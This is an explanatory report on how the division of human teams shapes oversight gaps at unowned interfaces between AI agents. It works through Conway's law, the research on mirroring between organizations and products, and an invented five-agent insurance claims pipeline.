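# How organizational structure shapes oversight gaps in multi-agent AI systems

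## What does it mean for a connection between AI agents to have no owner?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over several steps and takes actions along the way, which might include searching a database, editing a file or sending a payment. Most current agents run on a large language model. There is no settled definition, and the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), instead lists features that agents usually share: some independence in planning, deciding and acting. In a multi-agent system, several agents pass work or messages to one another. The simplest pattern is a sequence, where each agent's output becomes the next one's input. Another common pattern has a supervising agent that calls on specialist agents as needed.

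Companies can end up with such systems simply because each business unit automates its own part of work that spans several units. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) gives the example of a new hire: an HR agent processes the person, IT agents set up access, and finance agents set up payroll. It would save time if these agents dealt with each other directly. Each agent has a team responsible for it, but it is less clear who is responsible for the connections between agents.

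Connections without an owner are still partly a future problem. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) asked people at insurers, marketplaces, financial firms and startups what they were running. They found many agents but few that anyone had connected on purpose, and no company that deliberately linked different agents across several business functions. The staged systems they found often run one agent at a time and pass the original request along in full, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. They expect companies to connect more agents later because it would be efficient.

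An interface is any point where one component or agent depends on what another does or sends, such as a message, a call from one program to another, or a shared file. A handoff is the passing of a task, data or authority from one agent to another across an interface. Reid and colleagues describe a claims-triage agent that hands a case to an assessment agent as a set of fields (claim number, policy number, incident date, amount, supporting documents). The agent could instead hand over the case as a paragraph of prose, but a program can check the fields for gaps much more easily.

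Oversight of these systems requires people who can notice that something is wrong, stop it, and answer for it afterwards. Reid and colleagues use "oversight" to mean keeping agent activity visible so that the humans responsible can interpret it and intervene, which is close to the first two requirements. They also want an identifiable party to be answerable for each agent, including its actions, the business process it executes and the guardrails around it. That rule seems sensible, but it covers each agent separately. If two agents each have an answerable owner and the problem lies in how one agent interprets the other's output, the rule doesn't obviously settle who is answerable.

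An oversight gap exists when a behavior has no one in a position to notice it, no one to stop it, or no one to answer for it. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) describes practitioners who fear that agents will keep giving themselves tasks with no clear human owner to use the kill switch.

### Conway's argument

The reason to look for such gaps in how teams are divided comes from a 1968 article by the programmer Melvin Conway in the computing magazine *Datamation*. *Harvard Business Review* had already rejected it on the grounds that Conway had not proved his thesis.

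Conway (1968) argues in *How Do Committees Invent?* that nobody can delegate design work without some idea of what the parts will be. Before the full design effort begins, someone sketches a provisional division of the system, and groups form around its parts. In doing so, the organizers have already made some design decisions, knowingly or not. They have ruled out any design that would need two groups to cooperate without a channel between them. Conway therefore remarks that no design group is "both organized and unbiased". Each further delegation narrows the options again and creates a coordination problem, because the groups eventually have to fit their pieces together.

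A system can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each subsystem and a line for each interface. The organization that designed it can be drawn the same way, with a dot for each design group and a line between groups that communicate. If a line joins subsystems x and y, the groups that designed them, X and Y, must have negotiated and agreed on an interface specification, so a line joins X and Y as well. If no line joins x and y, the groups had nothing to negotiate, and no line joins X and Y. The two graphs therefore have the same structure, except that a group that designed several subsystems appears as a single dot. Mathematicians call this kind of structure-preserving map a homomorphism.

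Conway concluded that organizations that design systems are "constrained to produce designs which are copies of the communication structures ...", which is now known as Conway's law. In one of the article's examples, a contract research organization had eight people to write two compilers. It put five people on the COBOL compiler and three on the ALGOL compiler. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

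Conway made this argument cautiously. He put the word "proof" in quotation marks and conceded in a footnote that the claim may be trivial, depending on what counts as meaningful negotiation. The argument depends mostly on the step where the two groups *must* have agreed. For a conventional program that step is fairly plausible, since data in an unexpected format tends to make the program fail, and then the teams have to talk. Language models weaken it. An agent that accepts free text can usually produce something from whatever it receives, so one team can point its agent at another team's output without any conversation, and the result may well look fine. Reid and colleagues list free-text handoffs among the conditions that make failures more likely, because neither agent can reliably tell what the other knows or needs. If that is right, agents could produce more exceptions to Conway's law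 than older software did. This is a conjecture, but it is one reason to take the exceptions seriously.

### A claims pipeline with five teams

*The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016), a review of 142 studies, provides a way to compare a system with its organization and so find the exceptions. Two components have a technical dependency when a change in one may require a change in the other. An organizational tie is a link between people or teams that lets them coordinate, such as regular communication, a shared site or a shared employer. Mirroring is the correspondence between technical dependencies and organizational ties. The term covers cases where the organization shapes the system, where the system shapes the organization, and where both happen.

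Their method compares two square grids, one showing dependencies between tasks and the other showing ties between people. Suppose Alice has Task 1, Bob has Task 2 and Carol has Task 3, and the only dependency is that Task 2 depends on Task 1. The task grid has an x in the column for Task 1 and the row for Task 2. A tie between Alice and Bob goes in the same cell of the people grid. If mirroring holds, the two grids have marks in the same cells. Carol needs no ties because her task has no dependencies.

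Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes Project Nemo, a system of AI agents launched in Australia in July 2025 for claims of up to A$500 over food that spoiled in a power cut. A planner agent starts the workflow and a cyber agent monitors data security. Other agents check the coverage, the weather and signs of fraud, and another calculates the payout. An audit agent then summarizes all the decisions for a human, who decides whether to pay. Allianz doesn't say which team owns which agent, though staff do call the cyber agent "Jane's agent", after the security officer who helped oversee the design of its governance process. People fairly easily come to name an agent after a colleague, but they probably don't do the same for a connection between two agents.

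From here on, we use a simpler, invented example. An insurer runs five agents, and a different team builds and maintains each one. Team A's intake agent receives claims. Team B's document agent reads receipts and reports. Team C's fraud agent scores each claim for suspicion. Team D has the payment agent. Team E's orchestrator tells the other four when to run and what to work on.

The agents have eight dependencies. Claims go from intake to documents, then to fraud, then to payment. Intake also sends the customer's payment details straight to the payment agent. The remaining four dependencies run from the orchestrator to each of the other agents. In the grid below, an x means that the agent in the row depends on the agent in the column.

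| | Intake | Documents | Fraud | Payment | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intake** | * | | | | x |
| **Documents** | x | * | | | x |
| **Fraud** | | x | * | | x |
| **Payment** | x | | x | * | x |
| **Orchestrator** | | | | | * |

Four pairs of teams talk regularly about their agents: A and B, C and D, E and A, and E and B. Communication goes both ways, so each pair fills two cells.

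| | Team A | Team B | Team C | Team D | Team E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Team A** | A | ab | | | ae |
| **Team B** | ab | B | | | be |
| **Team C** | | | C | cd | |
| **Team D** | | | cd | D | |
| **Team E** | ae | be | | | E |

The first grid has an x in the row for fraud and the column for documents. In the second grid, the matching cell, row C and column B, is empty. The fraud agent depends on the document agent, but the two teams never discuss this dependency. Their connection is an unmatched interface, meaning a known technical dependency between two components whose teams do not communicate directly about it. The example contains at least one other unmatched interface.

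The result depends on what counts as a tie. Colfer and Baldwin's list includes a shared employer, and all five teams work for the same insurer, so by that measure every cell would be full and no gaps would appear. Direct communication is the stricter test. The first grid also includes only known dependencies, so it omits any that nobody has recorded.

The empty cell could cause trouble when one team changes its agent. Suppose the document agent leaves the amount blank when it can't read a receipt, and the fraud agent treats a blank as a warning sign. Team B then changes its agent to fill in a best guess, which counts as an improvement on team B's own tests. The fraud agent stops receiving blanks, its scores drift down, and the payment agent pays claims that would previously have gone to a person for review. Team B doesn't know that the fraud agent relied on the blanks, and team C doesn't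 know that they have stopped. Each agent is still doing what its team built it to do. Reid and colleagues warn about this sort of case when they say that safe agents do not necessarily make a safe system.

A firm can reduce this problem without regular meetings through partial mirroring, which means dividing the work along the system's modules but keeping knowledge that extends beyond them. If someone on team C had understood how document reading works, they might have asked where the blanks went.

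### Unmatched is not the same as unowned

An unowned interface is one that no named person or team has both the duty and the authority to check. Talking is neither.

Teams A and B talk every week, so the interface between intake and documents is matched. It would still be unowned if the engineers fixed its problems as favors to each other and nobody had the job of checking what crosses it or the right to hold back a release. An interface can also be owned but unmatched. For example, the insurer could make team C responsible for everything that arrives from the document agent and let it block team B's releases, but team C might do the whole job with automatic checks and never speak to team B.

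A team owns an interface only if it has both the job of monitoring it and the power to intervene. If management asks team C to monitor the documents but gives it no power to stop anything, the interface still has no owner. Team E's orchestrator could stop sending work to any agent in the pipeline, but team E doesn't own the interface either, because nobody has asked it to check what the agents send each other.

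In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) make a related distinction between the interface boundary, where tasks start and work is routed, and the accountability boundary, where responsibility, evidence, review and signoff sit. They argue that AI orchestration can move the first without moving the second. The paper is theoretical and mostly about boundaries between companies, so it doesn't show how often this happens inside one. They also note that ownership becomes harder to see when decision rules move from formal systems into an agent's written instructions, where they have no formal owner, version history or test record. For example, the rule that a blank amount is suspicious could easily be one sentence in the fraud agent's prompt.

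Naming an owner may not prevent a responsibility gap, which is a harmful outcome for which no person can properly be held responsible. Even if the insurer gave every interface an owner, there might still be harms that no owner could have foreseen or prevented.

### Whose organization?

"Ownership" has a second meaning in this field, which causes confusion. OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs* asks developers to decide which agent owns the final answer to the user. In a handoff, control moves to a specialist agent, which then owns the reply. If a manager agent calls the specialist as a tool instead, the manager keeps ownership.

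The builders' organization, meaning the human teams that make and run the agents, is distinct from the agents' organization, meaning the roles and reporting lines those teams give the agents. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) formally defines the agents' organization as a tuple (R, μ, κ, ρ). R is a set of roles, μ assigns a language model to each role, κ is a single coordination mechanism, and ρ marks each role as responsible, accountable, consulted or informed, as a management chart would. At most one role may be accountable, so the definition permits an organization in which none is. Even when one is, a model fills that role, and as Reid and colleagues note, deterrents such as dismissal or liability don't apply to agents.

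Conway's law has been applied to both AI agents and human teams. *The Specification Gap* (2026), an experiment with coding agents, treats the set of agents as the "organization" and their shared specification as its "communication". This is reasonable to study, but the results are not about human teams. Colfer and Baldwin, writing earlier, would look for ties between people. Where a machine performs a task, they would count tending the machine as a person's task.

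In the insurer's pipeline, the agents' organization chart shows no gap, because the document agent and the fraud agent both report to the orchestrator. But among the people who built the agents, teams B and C have never spoken to each other. The builders' organization matters more for oversight, because responsibility for checking must ultimately rest with someone who can be held accountable.

### Three claims

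To infer from a company's structure where its oversight gaps are, we need three claims. The mirroring claim is that systems mirror the organizations that build them. The fault claim is that mismatches between a system and its organization cause faults. The transfer claim is that both of these claims also hold for AI agents, and that with agents the mismatches produce oversight gaps.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Products might mirror organizations closely while the few mismatches do no harm, or mirroring might be weak and each mismatch dangerous. The mirroring and fault claims are also in slight tension. If Conway's "must" held without exception, no working system would contain an unmatched interface, so there would be no mismatches to cause faults. A correlation between mismatches and faults would not be enough to establish the fault claim, because difficult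 parts of a system might lead to both faults and awkward team boundaries.

The claim that these findings transfer to AI agents has the least support, because most of the studies that Colfer and Baldwin reviewed appeared between 2000 and 2015, before companies had language-model agents to connect. A fault also isn't necessarily an oversight gap. If someone on team C spots the missing blanks within the hour and has the authority to make team B roll back the change, the insurer has only had a bug. And "the team that built the agent" may be too simple a unit. IMDA warns that several actors, including outside vendors, can be involved in different parts of an agent's life cycle, which diffuses accountability. Team C, for example, may have written the fraud agent's instructions but have no say over the model that processes them.

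## Do products take the shape of the organizations that build them?

The mirroring claim is the oldest of the three and has the most evidence behind it. Much of that evidence comes from the 142 studies that Colfer and Baldwin reviewed, so it matters how they found the studies and what they counted as a match.

In 2009 they searched 19 journals, mostly in management and engineering, for terms such as "modularity" together with "division of labor" or "organizational structure". They ran the same search on an index of computing research to catch work on open-source software. After removing duplicates, pure theory, simulations and unrelated articles, they had 141 candidates. They dropped 35 after reading the abstracts, then added relevant studies they already knew or found through the remaining articles, which gave them 130 to read in full. Twenty-seven of these had too little data to compare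 technical dependencies with organizational ties, which left 103. They found another 39 in a second search in 2015.

In 68 descriptive studies out of the 142, researchers asked whether technical dependencies and organizational ties line up. In the other 74, they asked whether organizations perform better when they do. Of the descriptive studies, 18 concern open collaborative projects, mainly open-source software, where most researchers found no match. The other 50 concern firms and industries. For each one, Colfer and Baldwin recorded whether the correlation was strong, partial or absent.

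| Type of study | Studies | Strong match | Partial match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industries | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Within one firm | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Buyers and suppliers | 17 | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Management of knowledge | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Alliances and consortia | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| **All** | **50** | **35 (70%)** | **11 (22%)** | **4 (8%)** |

A "strong match" means something different in each row. In all seven industry studies, the industry broke up into more specialized firms after a more modular design arrived, as the computer industry did after IBM introduced System/360, the first modular computer system. For buyers and suppliers, a strong match means that companies tended to outsource the more modular components. Only the within-firm studies, the row closest to the insurer's five teams, are mainly about who talks to whom. In 12 of those 16 studies, people's communication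 followed the technical dependencies in their work.

Support for the idea that products mirror the organizations that build them is weaker in studies of knowledge and of alliances. Mirroring in these studies is usually partial, because companies often invest in understanding technology they don't build themselves.

Three of the four firm studies that found no match at all between product and organization were about software. This is a little worrying for anyone who wants to apply the result to AI agents, which are software too. But software is the most heavily studied industry in the sample, and Colfer and Baldwin note that most of the software organizations in the firm studies did match their products.

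### What the 70% figure covers

The 70% figure is the share of studies in which researchers found a strong match, not the share of interfaces that the right people talk about. Colfer and Baldwin counted each study equally, whatever its size, and did not pool the strength of the correlations. A company could count as a clear case of mirroring and still have a dozen unmatched interfaces. If oversight gaps tend to occur at those interfaces, the review gives no way to estimate how many gaps a company should expect.

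Colfer and Baldwin also describe their studies as "far from a random sample". Researchers chose which sites to study, and the search terms favored authors who already thought in terms of modularity. Papers that found no pattern may have been harder to publish. Software (39 studies), cars (19) and semiconductors (15) are the most common subjects, while banking has two studies, healthcare has one, and insurance has no entry of its own. The sample ends in mid-2015.

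These problems probably don't overturn the finding. Researchers saw the pattern in many industries and with quite different methods, so an artifact is hard to believe as the whole explanation. But the review supports the claim that mirroring is common within firms much better than it supports any particular rate.

### Which comes first?

A correlation between organization and design has two opposite explanations. In Conway's, the organization shapes the design, because groups that can't communicate can't agree on an interface. In 1967 the organization theorist James Thompson, apparently unaware of Conway's work, proposed the reverse, that the technology shapes the organization. As Colfer and Baldwin summarize his argument, people can only handle so much information, so those whose tasks depend on each other should sit together, talk more and have a common way to settle disputes. Managers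 should first group the people whose work is most interdependent, then cluster those groups into larger ones.

Both explanations could be true of the same company. Colfer and Baldwin remark that management scholars tend to treat technology as fixed and organizations as something to design, while engineers tend to do the reverse. People can change either one with some effort. If employees keep adding and dropping contacts and dependencies as problems come up, the two will gradually come to match without anyone planning it.

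The direction of influence matters for predicting oversight gaps. If Conway is right, someone could look at the insurer's five teams before they build anything and guess which agents will be poorly connected. If Thompson is right, the teams' conversations should gradually adjust to the pipeline, so unmatched interfaces should be most common just after someone adds or changes an agent.

### The same job, done by different organizations

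Earlier researchers had mostly looked inside single projects, such as the design of one jet engine, and had taken the technical dependencies as given. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, instead compared products that do the same job but come from very different organizations. If the job dictates the design, the products should look similar inside. If the organization shapes the design, they should look different. (Baldwin is an author of both this study and the review, so they are not fully independent.)

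The tightly coupled organizations in the comparison are fairly small teams of employees who share a goal, usually work at one site and answer to managers. The loosely coupled ones consist of volunteers scattered across many organizations and countries, with no formal authority over each other. MacCormack and colleagues predicted that the loosely coupled groups would build more modular products, meaning that a change to one part would have less effect on the others.

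To measure this, they used software to extract the dependencies between the source files that make up each program. A file that calls a function in another file depends on that file. They then calculated each product's propagation cost, which is the share of component pairs that are linked directly or indirectly. It estimates how much of the system a change to one component could reach, on average.

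In a chain of three components, A depends on B and B depends on C. In the grid below, a 1 means that the row's component depends on the column's, directly or through others. The method also counts each component as depending on itself.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Three of the 1s are on the diagonal, two are the direct dependencies, and the last is A's indirect dependence on C. Six of the nine cells are therefore 1s, so the propagation cost is 6/9, or about 67%. Removing B's dependence on C also removes A's indirect dependence on C, which lowers the propagation cost to 4/9, or about 44%.

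For larger systems, matrix multiplication can be used to trace the links. If M is the grid of direct dependencies, M² shows the links that take two steps, M³ those that take three, and so on. Adding these grids and the diagonal gives the full set of links. The propagation cost is the number of filled cells divided by N², where N is the number of components.

By this measure, the insurer's pipeline has a propagation cost of 60%, because 15 of the 25 cells in its grid are filled, five on the diagonal, eight by direct dependencies and two by indirect ones. One indirect dependency is the payment agent's on the document agent, which is how team B's improvement could lead to payouts that nobody had reviewed. The 60% can't be compared with the figures for large products, because the diagonal fills a larger share of a small grid. MacCormack and colleagues also found that propagation cost tends to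 stay level or fall as a system grows, so they paired products of similar size where they could.

| Type of product | Loosely coupled | Tightly coupled | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash, 7.7% | MyBooks, 47.1% | 6.1 |
| Word processor | AbiWord, 8.3% | StarWriter, 41.8% | 5.1 |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric, 23.6% | StarCalc, 54.3% | 2.3 |
| Operating system | Linux 2.1.32, 7.2% | Solaris, 22.6% | 3.1 |
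| Operating system | Linux 2.6.8, 7.2% | XNU, 24.8% | 3.4 |
| Database | MySQL, 11.3% | Berkeley DB, 43.2% | 3.8 |

The tightly coupled organization built the more entangled product in every comparison, and MacCormack and colleagues found differences of up to a factor of six. They estimate that a change to one file in Solaris could affect more than 2,400 others on average. Solaris is nearly twice the size of the Linux version it was compared with, so they also compared XNU, the core of Apple's Mac operating system, with a Linux version of about the same size. If the type of organization made no difference, the chance of the results matching the prediction for all five types of product would be 1 in 32.

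The gap comes from how the dependencies chain together, not from the number of direct dependencies. Gnumeric has more direct dependencies than StarCalc, relative to its size, but less than half the propagation cost. People find these chains hard to see. MacCormack and colleagues write that the commercial managers they worked with almost always believed their designs were highly modular. A company that based its dependency grid on its managers' impressions would probably miss many indirect links.

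Gnumeric was the outlier among the open-source products, so the researchers checked who had written it. One person had made almost 40% of the changes, and four people had made about 70%. For the Apache web server, an open-source project with a propagation cost below 1%, the top four had made less than 25%. Gnumeric's developers were thus closer to a small company team than to a scattered community, which is consistent with the mirroring hypothesis. However, the researchers looked for this explanation only after seeing the anomaly.

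### Other explanations for the difference

MacCormack and colleagues offer two explanations but can't distinguish between them. The first is that connections between modules build up without being planned. Engineers who share an office can easily find out how a colleague's module works and use that knowledge to improve their own, which ties the two modules together. Volunteers who never meet create fewer of these connections. The second explanation is that designers deliberately choose a structure that suits their goals. A company may care most about speed or features, while an open-source project has to be modular or newcomers won't understand enough of it to contribute.

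A product's design might also shape the organization that builds it. Volunteers can choose among many open-source projects, and they may be drawn to the ones that are already modular. Gnumeric's history could also be explained this way. Its contributors fell from more than 50 in a year to between 10 and 15, and MacCormack and colleagues suggest that its tightly integrated design may have put people off.

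The comparison also has some weaknesses. Companies rarely share their code, so some of the "commercial" products are stand-ins. StarWriter, for example, began inside a company that was later sold, and the researchers used the first version released under an open-source license. They matched products by purpose and size without testing whether each pair did exactly the same things. Open-source projects also often start later, so their developers can learn from earlier products, although Linux and Solaris date from about the same time and both draw on the older Unix system.

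The study by MacCormack and colleagues is good evidence that the way people work together affects how entangled their product becomes. Its main limitation for predicting oversight gaps is that it compares whole organizations. MacCormack and colleagues did not check whether a boundary between two particular teams coincides with a boundary between two particular modules. This also explains why open-source software fits the mirroring hypothesis well in this study, yet supplied most of the exceptions in Colfer and Baldwin's review. A scattered community can produce a modular product even if the people who work on two dependent files never speak.

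### Evidence since 2015

Later reviewers have sounded less confident. In *Product and Organizational Modularity*, Sorkun and Furlan sorted the literature into "orthodox" papers that confirm the hypothesis and a "critique" group that disputes it. They found that neither research setting nor method explained the disagreement, according to Burton, Sarpong and O'Regan's *Architectural correspondence, architectural misting and innovation*, and pointed to conditions such as the product's complexity and how fast its technology changes.

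Burton and colleagues write that most studies across firms show mirroring to be hard to sustain or even undesirable. They are partly judging whether mirroring is a good idea, which the 17 descriptive studies did not do, so their conclusion can't be compared directly with the 13 strong matches out of 17. They also say that researchers have paid much less attention to whether organizations shape products than to the reverse. This means there is less research on Conway's version, which is the one that would allow a prediction from the organization chart. One study they mention is close to the insurer's business. Burton and Galvin tracked UK financial services from the mid-1980s to 2014 and found that periods with and without mirroring were both common, and that these periods came after innovations in the products.

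Software repositories give researchers much finer data, because they record who changed which file and often who discussed it. Mauerer, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence*, studied 25 large open-source projects in three-month windows. They looked for pairs of developers who had changed the same file or two dependent files, and checked whether the two had communicated by email or on the project's issue tracker. Then they shuffled the connections at random, without changing how many each developer and file had, and counted again. The real counts were almost always far from the shuffled ones.

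But finding a non-random pattern is weaker than finding that products mirror organizations. Mauerer and colleagues found that pairs of developers who communicated and pairs who didn't both occurred in non-random numbers. In their figures for HBase, a database project, the typical file had only pairs who hadn't communicated. Some of those developers may have talked in places the researchers couldn't see. Still, at the level of individual files, dependencies without matching communication seem ordinary, at least in open-source projects.

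*A Quantitative Study on Conway's Law in Technical Architectures* (Grewe, 2025) reports a strong correlation between the modularity of software and the modularity of the network of people who write it. Grewe counts two people as collaborating if they recently changed the same code. Some of the correlation could come from this measure, because in software made of small, separate pieces, fewer people will change the same piece whether or not they talk.

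The choice of technical measure matters as well. *Software Coupling Metrics*, an evaluation of projects at the company Cadmatic, compares structural coupling (dependencies in the code), logical coupling (parts that tend to change together) and organizational coupling (parts that share developers). Logical and organizational coupling correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with structural coupling. So a company might seem to mirror its software when researchers look at which parts change together, but hardly at all when they look at what the code calls. The fraud agent's reliance on blank amounts would not appear in a list of calls. It would show up only when a change to one agent forced a change to the other.

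Mani, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Coupling as a Leading Indicator of Microservice Architecture Degradation*, provide some newer evidence on the direction of the link between organization and architecture. They studied Spinnaker, a system built from microservices, which are small programs that run separately and call on one another. They tested whether past changes in one series of measurements help to predict later changes in another. Spikes in developers' work across several services came before instability within services and jumps in the coupling between them. After running the test in reverse as a check, they concluded that the link runs from how people work to the state of the architecture. The result favors Conway, but the study was a pilot on one system, and a factor that comes first isn't necessarily the cause.

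*Causal symmetrization as an empirical signature of operational autonomy in complex systems* (Gosme, 2025) applied a similar test to 50 open-source projects and found influence in both directions. In young projects, developers' activity predicted the software's structure better than the reverse. In mature projects the two were nearly even, with a ratio of 0.94, where 1 is an exact balance. This is roughly what we would expect if Conway's effect is strongest at the beginning and the existing code later constrains the developers. The evidence for that is thin, however, because Gosme measured how active developers were but not the ties between them, and the result weakens or reverses with some ways of dividing a project's life into early and late.

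This is harder to apply if teams and components don't match one to one. In the insurer's pipeline each agent has one team, just as common industry advice recommends one team per microservice. Li, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) say in *Toward Organizational Decoupling in Microservices Through Key Developer Allocation* that this advice is not commonly followed, especially where many developers contribute heavily to several services. Li and Janes (2026) add in *Organizational Cohesion in Microservice Architectures* that researchers have paid comparatively little attention to how closely contributors' work follows service boundaries. If companies staff their agents in the same way, an engineer who works on both the document agent and the fraud agent might know about the blanks even though teams B and C never meet. A grid of teams would then show an unmatched interface even though one person understands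 it.

For AI agents, a test has so far only been proposed. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) sets out an "augmented Conway hypothesis" about software that people and agents write together. Researchers would map which people communicate, which agents delegate work to which, and which tasks rely on shared context. They would then check whether delegation and shared context help explain the software's structure after accounting for human communication. The hypothesis concerns agents that help build the software, whereas the insurer's agents are the product.

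## When does the match break down, and does that help or harm?

Besides the 68 descriptive studies, Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 74 studies of how well organizations performed. Four of these concern open collaborative projects. The other 70 concern firms and industries, and the table below counts their results.

| Did the organization match its product? | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored | 21 | 6 |
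| Partially mirrored | 20 | 0 |
| Not mirrored | 13 | 10 |
| **All** | **54** | **16** |

These counts add up to 70, but Colfer and Baldwin print a total of 64, and the percentages they base on it add up to 109%. Most of the difference arises because they list 20 results within firms but print a subtotal of 18, and list 35 for buyers and suppliers but print 32. The printed subtotals add up to 65, so the addition is also off by one. The article's text doesn't explain any of this. The counts are more likely to be right than the printed total, because 70 plus the four open projects plus 68 makes the full 142. Another possibility is that a few studies reported both a success and a failure and so appear twice.

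Mirrored organizations did well in 21 of 27 studies (78%) and unmirrored ones in 13 of 23 (57%). Both rates are probably too high, since management researchers like to study successful firms. All 13 unmirrored successes were firms that departed from mirroring on purpose, while all ten unmirrored failures were firms that had tried to fit their organization to the product but misjudged the product.

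### Open projects coordinate through shared tools

Mirroring fails most often in open collaborative projects. Researchers found no match in 10 of the 18 descriptive studies, a partial match in three and a strong match in five. In five of those ten, temporary groups worked on closely connected code in short bursts. In another four, the core developers contributed to many modules. Colfer and Baldwin classify the tenth as flawed.

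Shared digital tools make this possible. Contributors to the GNU Project, which develops free software, worked together over mailing lists and instant messages, often in real time. In FreeBSD, a free operating system, developers in different parts of the world contributed to the same module on the same day. In some programming contests, competitors could copy and alter each other's code, and the winning entry was the work of dozens of people.

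Some contributors don't communicate directly. They look at the current code, change it, submit the change and see what happens, and others react to the result. This is called stigmergy, a term that also describes how social insects coordinate. It works only if each person can choose what to do without knowing what the others are about to do. The code also has to be easy to understand and change, a combination that Colfer and Baldwin named "actionable transparency" in a 2010 version of their review.

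The insurer could try something similar by keeping all five agents' instructions in a shared repository, where team C could see that the document agent no longer leaves blanks. But the conditions are only partly met. Team C can't choose a good rule about blanks without knowing what team B plans to do with them. An agent's written instructions also give only a rough idea of how its language model will behave, so they are less transparent than ordinary code.

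Some researchers nevertheless count open-source software as evidence for mirroring, usually because its code is more modular than commercial code, as in MacCormack and colleagues' comparison. Four of the five studies with a strong match found this difference in modularity. In three other studies, researchers looked for particular groups that matched particular modules and found none. The code's structure helps explain how both results can be true. Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak found in 2014 that most of the software they examined has one tangled core with smaller pieces around it, and that open-source programs have smaller cores. A small core stops changes from spreading far, even if no group is responsible for any one module. The missing match between groups and modules is more relevant to oversight, because limiting how far changes spread doesn't put anyone in charge of a connection.

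Only four studies examined how well open projects perform. Mirrored work went well in three, and in the fourth a tangled component with several authors did badly. These studies are too few to settle much, but they give no reason to think that open projects benefit from lacking a match.

### Dividing the work too early

The ten unmirrored failures have a common cause, which Colfer and Baldwin call premature modularization. A firm adopts a new design that it believes is modular and divides the work accordingly, but the design has dependencies that nobody knew about. The separate groups have no established way to handle them, so they improvise, and performance suffers. Four of the cases occurred within firms and six between buyers and suppliers.

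The car industry provides the clearest contrast. *Modularity-as-Property, Modularization-as-Process, and ‘Modularity’-as-Frame* (MacDuffie, 2013) compared projects at Ford and Hyundai. Both companies started from the industry's usual definition of a module as a large chunk of neighboring parts that a supplier assembles and the carmaker installs in one step. This definition came from what was convenient on the assembly line. The front-end module, for example, contains the bumper, radiator, headlamps and airbag sensors, which sit together but do quite different jobs. By the late 1990s, carmakers wanted suppliers to design such modules as well as build them. Their model was the computer industry, where standard interfaces had let specialized firms innovate independently.

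Ford relied on that analogy and concentrated on clean boundaries between modules. According to MacDuffie, this made it harder to learn how the modules affected each other. From early on, Hyundai put more emphasis on modularization as a process, in which engineers set provisional boundaries and then learn about the dependencies that remain across them. It kept "quasi-integrated" arrangements that helped it improve the design over the long term. Colfer and Baldwin report that Ford moved fast and failed, while Hyundai moved more slowly and appeared to be succeeding.

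MacDuffie chose these two cases for their contrast, and the companies surely differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show that pace alone decided the outcome. Reluctance to change doesn't seem to explain it, though, because Jacobides, MacDuffie and Tae (2015) found that carmakers, including Ford, had led the efforts to transform their industry.

A smaller case from Colfer and Baldwin's sample shows the same problem at a single interface, where written specifications were not enough even for a simple part. Chrysler hired a supplier to develop windshield wipers for the Jeep Cherokee and gave it explicit interface specifications. The supplier misunderstood some of them, the design failed, and the two companies had to start again. On the second attempt, their engineers met in person and phoned each other daily, and the design worked.

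### The mirroring trap

A close match can also do harm. In five studies, firms whose structure closely matched their existing product struggled with changes that cut across its parts. Colfer and Baldwin call this the mirroring trap.

The best-known example is Henderson and Clark's 1990 study of companies that made photolithographic equipment, which prints circuit patterns onto chips. Henderson and Clark distinguished component knowledge, of each part, from architectural knowledge, of how the parts fit together. Tuna, Brusoni and Schulze, in *Architectural knowledge generation*, explain how architectural knowledge becomes fixed. As a product matures, engineers group around its components and focus on improving them. Their knowledge of the connections becomes tacit and survives mainly in habits about who talks to whom and which information matters. This works well until a new design rearranges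 the parts. The established equipment makers found it hard to adopt such designs, or even to see their advantages.

In another of the five cases, which is closer to an oversight failure, an aircraft manufacturing network relied on the organizational ties it had developed for an earlier design, and the resulting design flaws grounded two fleets. The American construction industry misses an opportunity instead. Its specialist firms match current building methods, so they can't easily adopt innovations that require several of them to change at once.

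The insurer could have the same problem even after repairing every gap in its grid. Suppose someone offers a model that reads receipts and judges whether they are suspicious in one step. Team B would probably assess it as a document reader and team C as a fraud detector. Neither team would be well placed to ask what the insurer loses by removing the handoff between reading and judging, which a person could have inspected.

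Tuna and colleagues followed one company, "Incuba" (a pseudonym), as it tried to escape the trap. Incuba makes incubators for the pharmaceutical industry, priced between $200,000 and $2 million. Engineers in separate departments worked one after another on the incubator's three main modules, but hidden dependencies remained between the components. Any innovation could trigger one and ruin the whole machine, so the designs stayed conservative.

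Management then set out to make the core product 30% faster and 30% cheaper to produce. The developers removed the existing boundaries within the machine and between the people. They studied single functions first, then the components, and finally the whole system. Tuna and colleagues conclude that component knowledge and architectural knowledge could not be neatly separated. This evidence comes from one firm, but if it holds more generally, a company can't simply give all questions about how parts connect to a separate group and leave everyone else to their own parts.

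### Knowing more than you make

Incuba's solution was a form of partial mirroring. All 20 cases of partial mirroring in the performance studies were successes, but Colfer and Baldwin warn that researchers looking for best practice tend to pick successful firms. We therefore can't tell from these cases whether other firms tried the same thing and failed. Partial mirroring also takes more resources to sustain than strict mirroring, and Tuna and colleagues note that it can slow projects down and lead to over-engineering.

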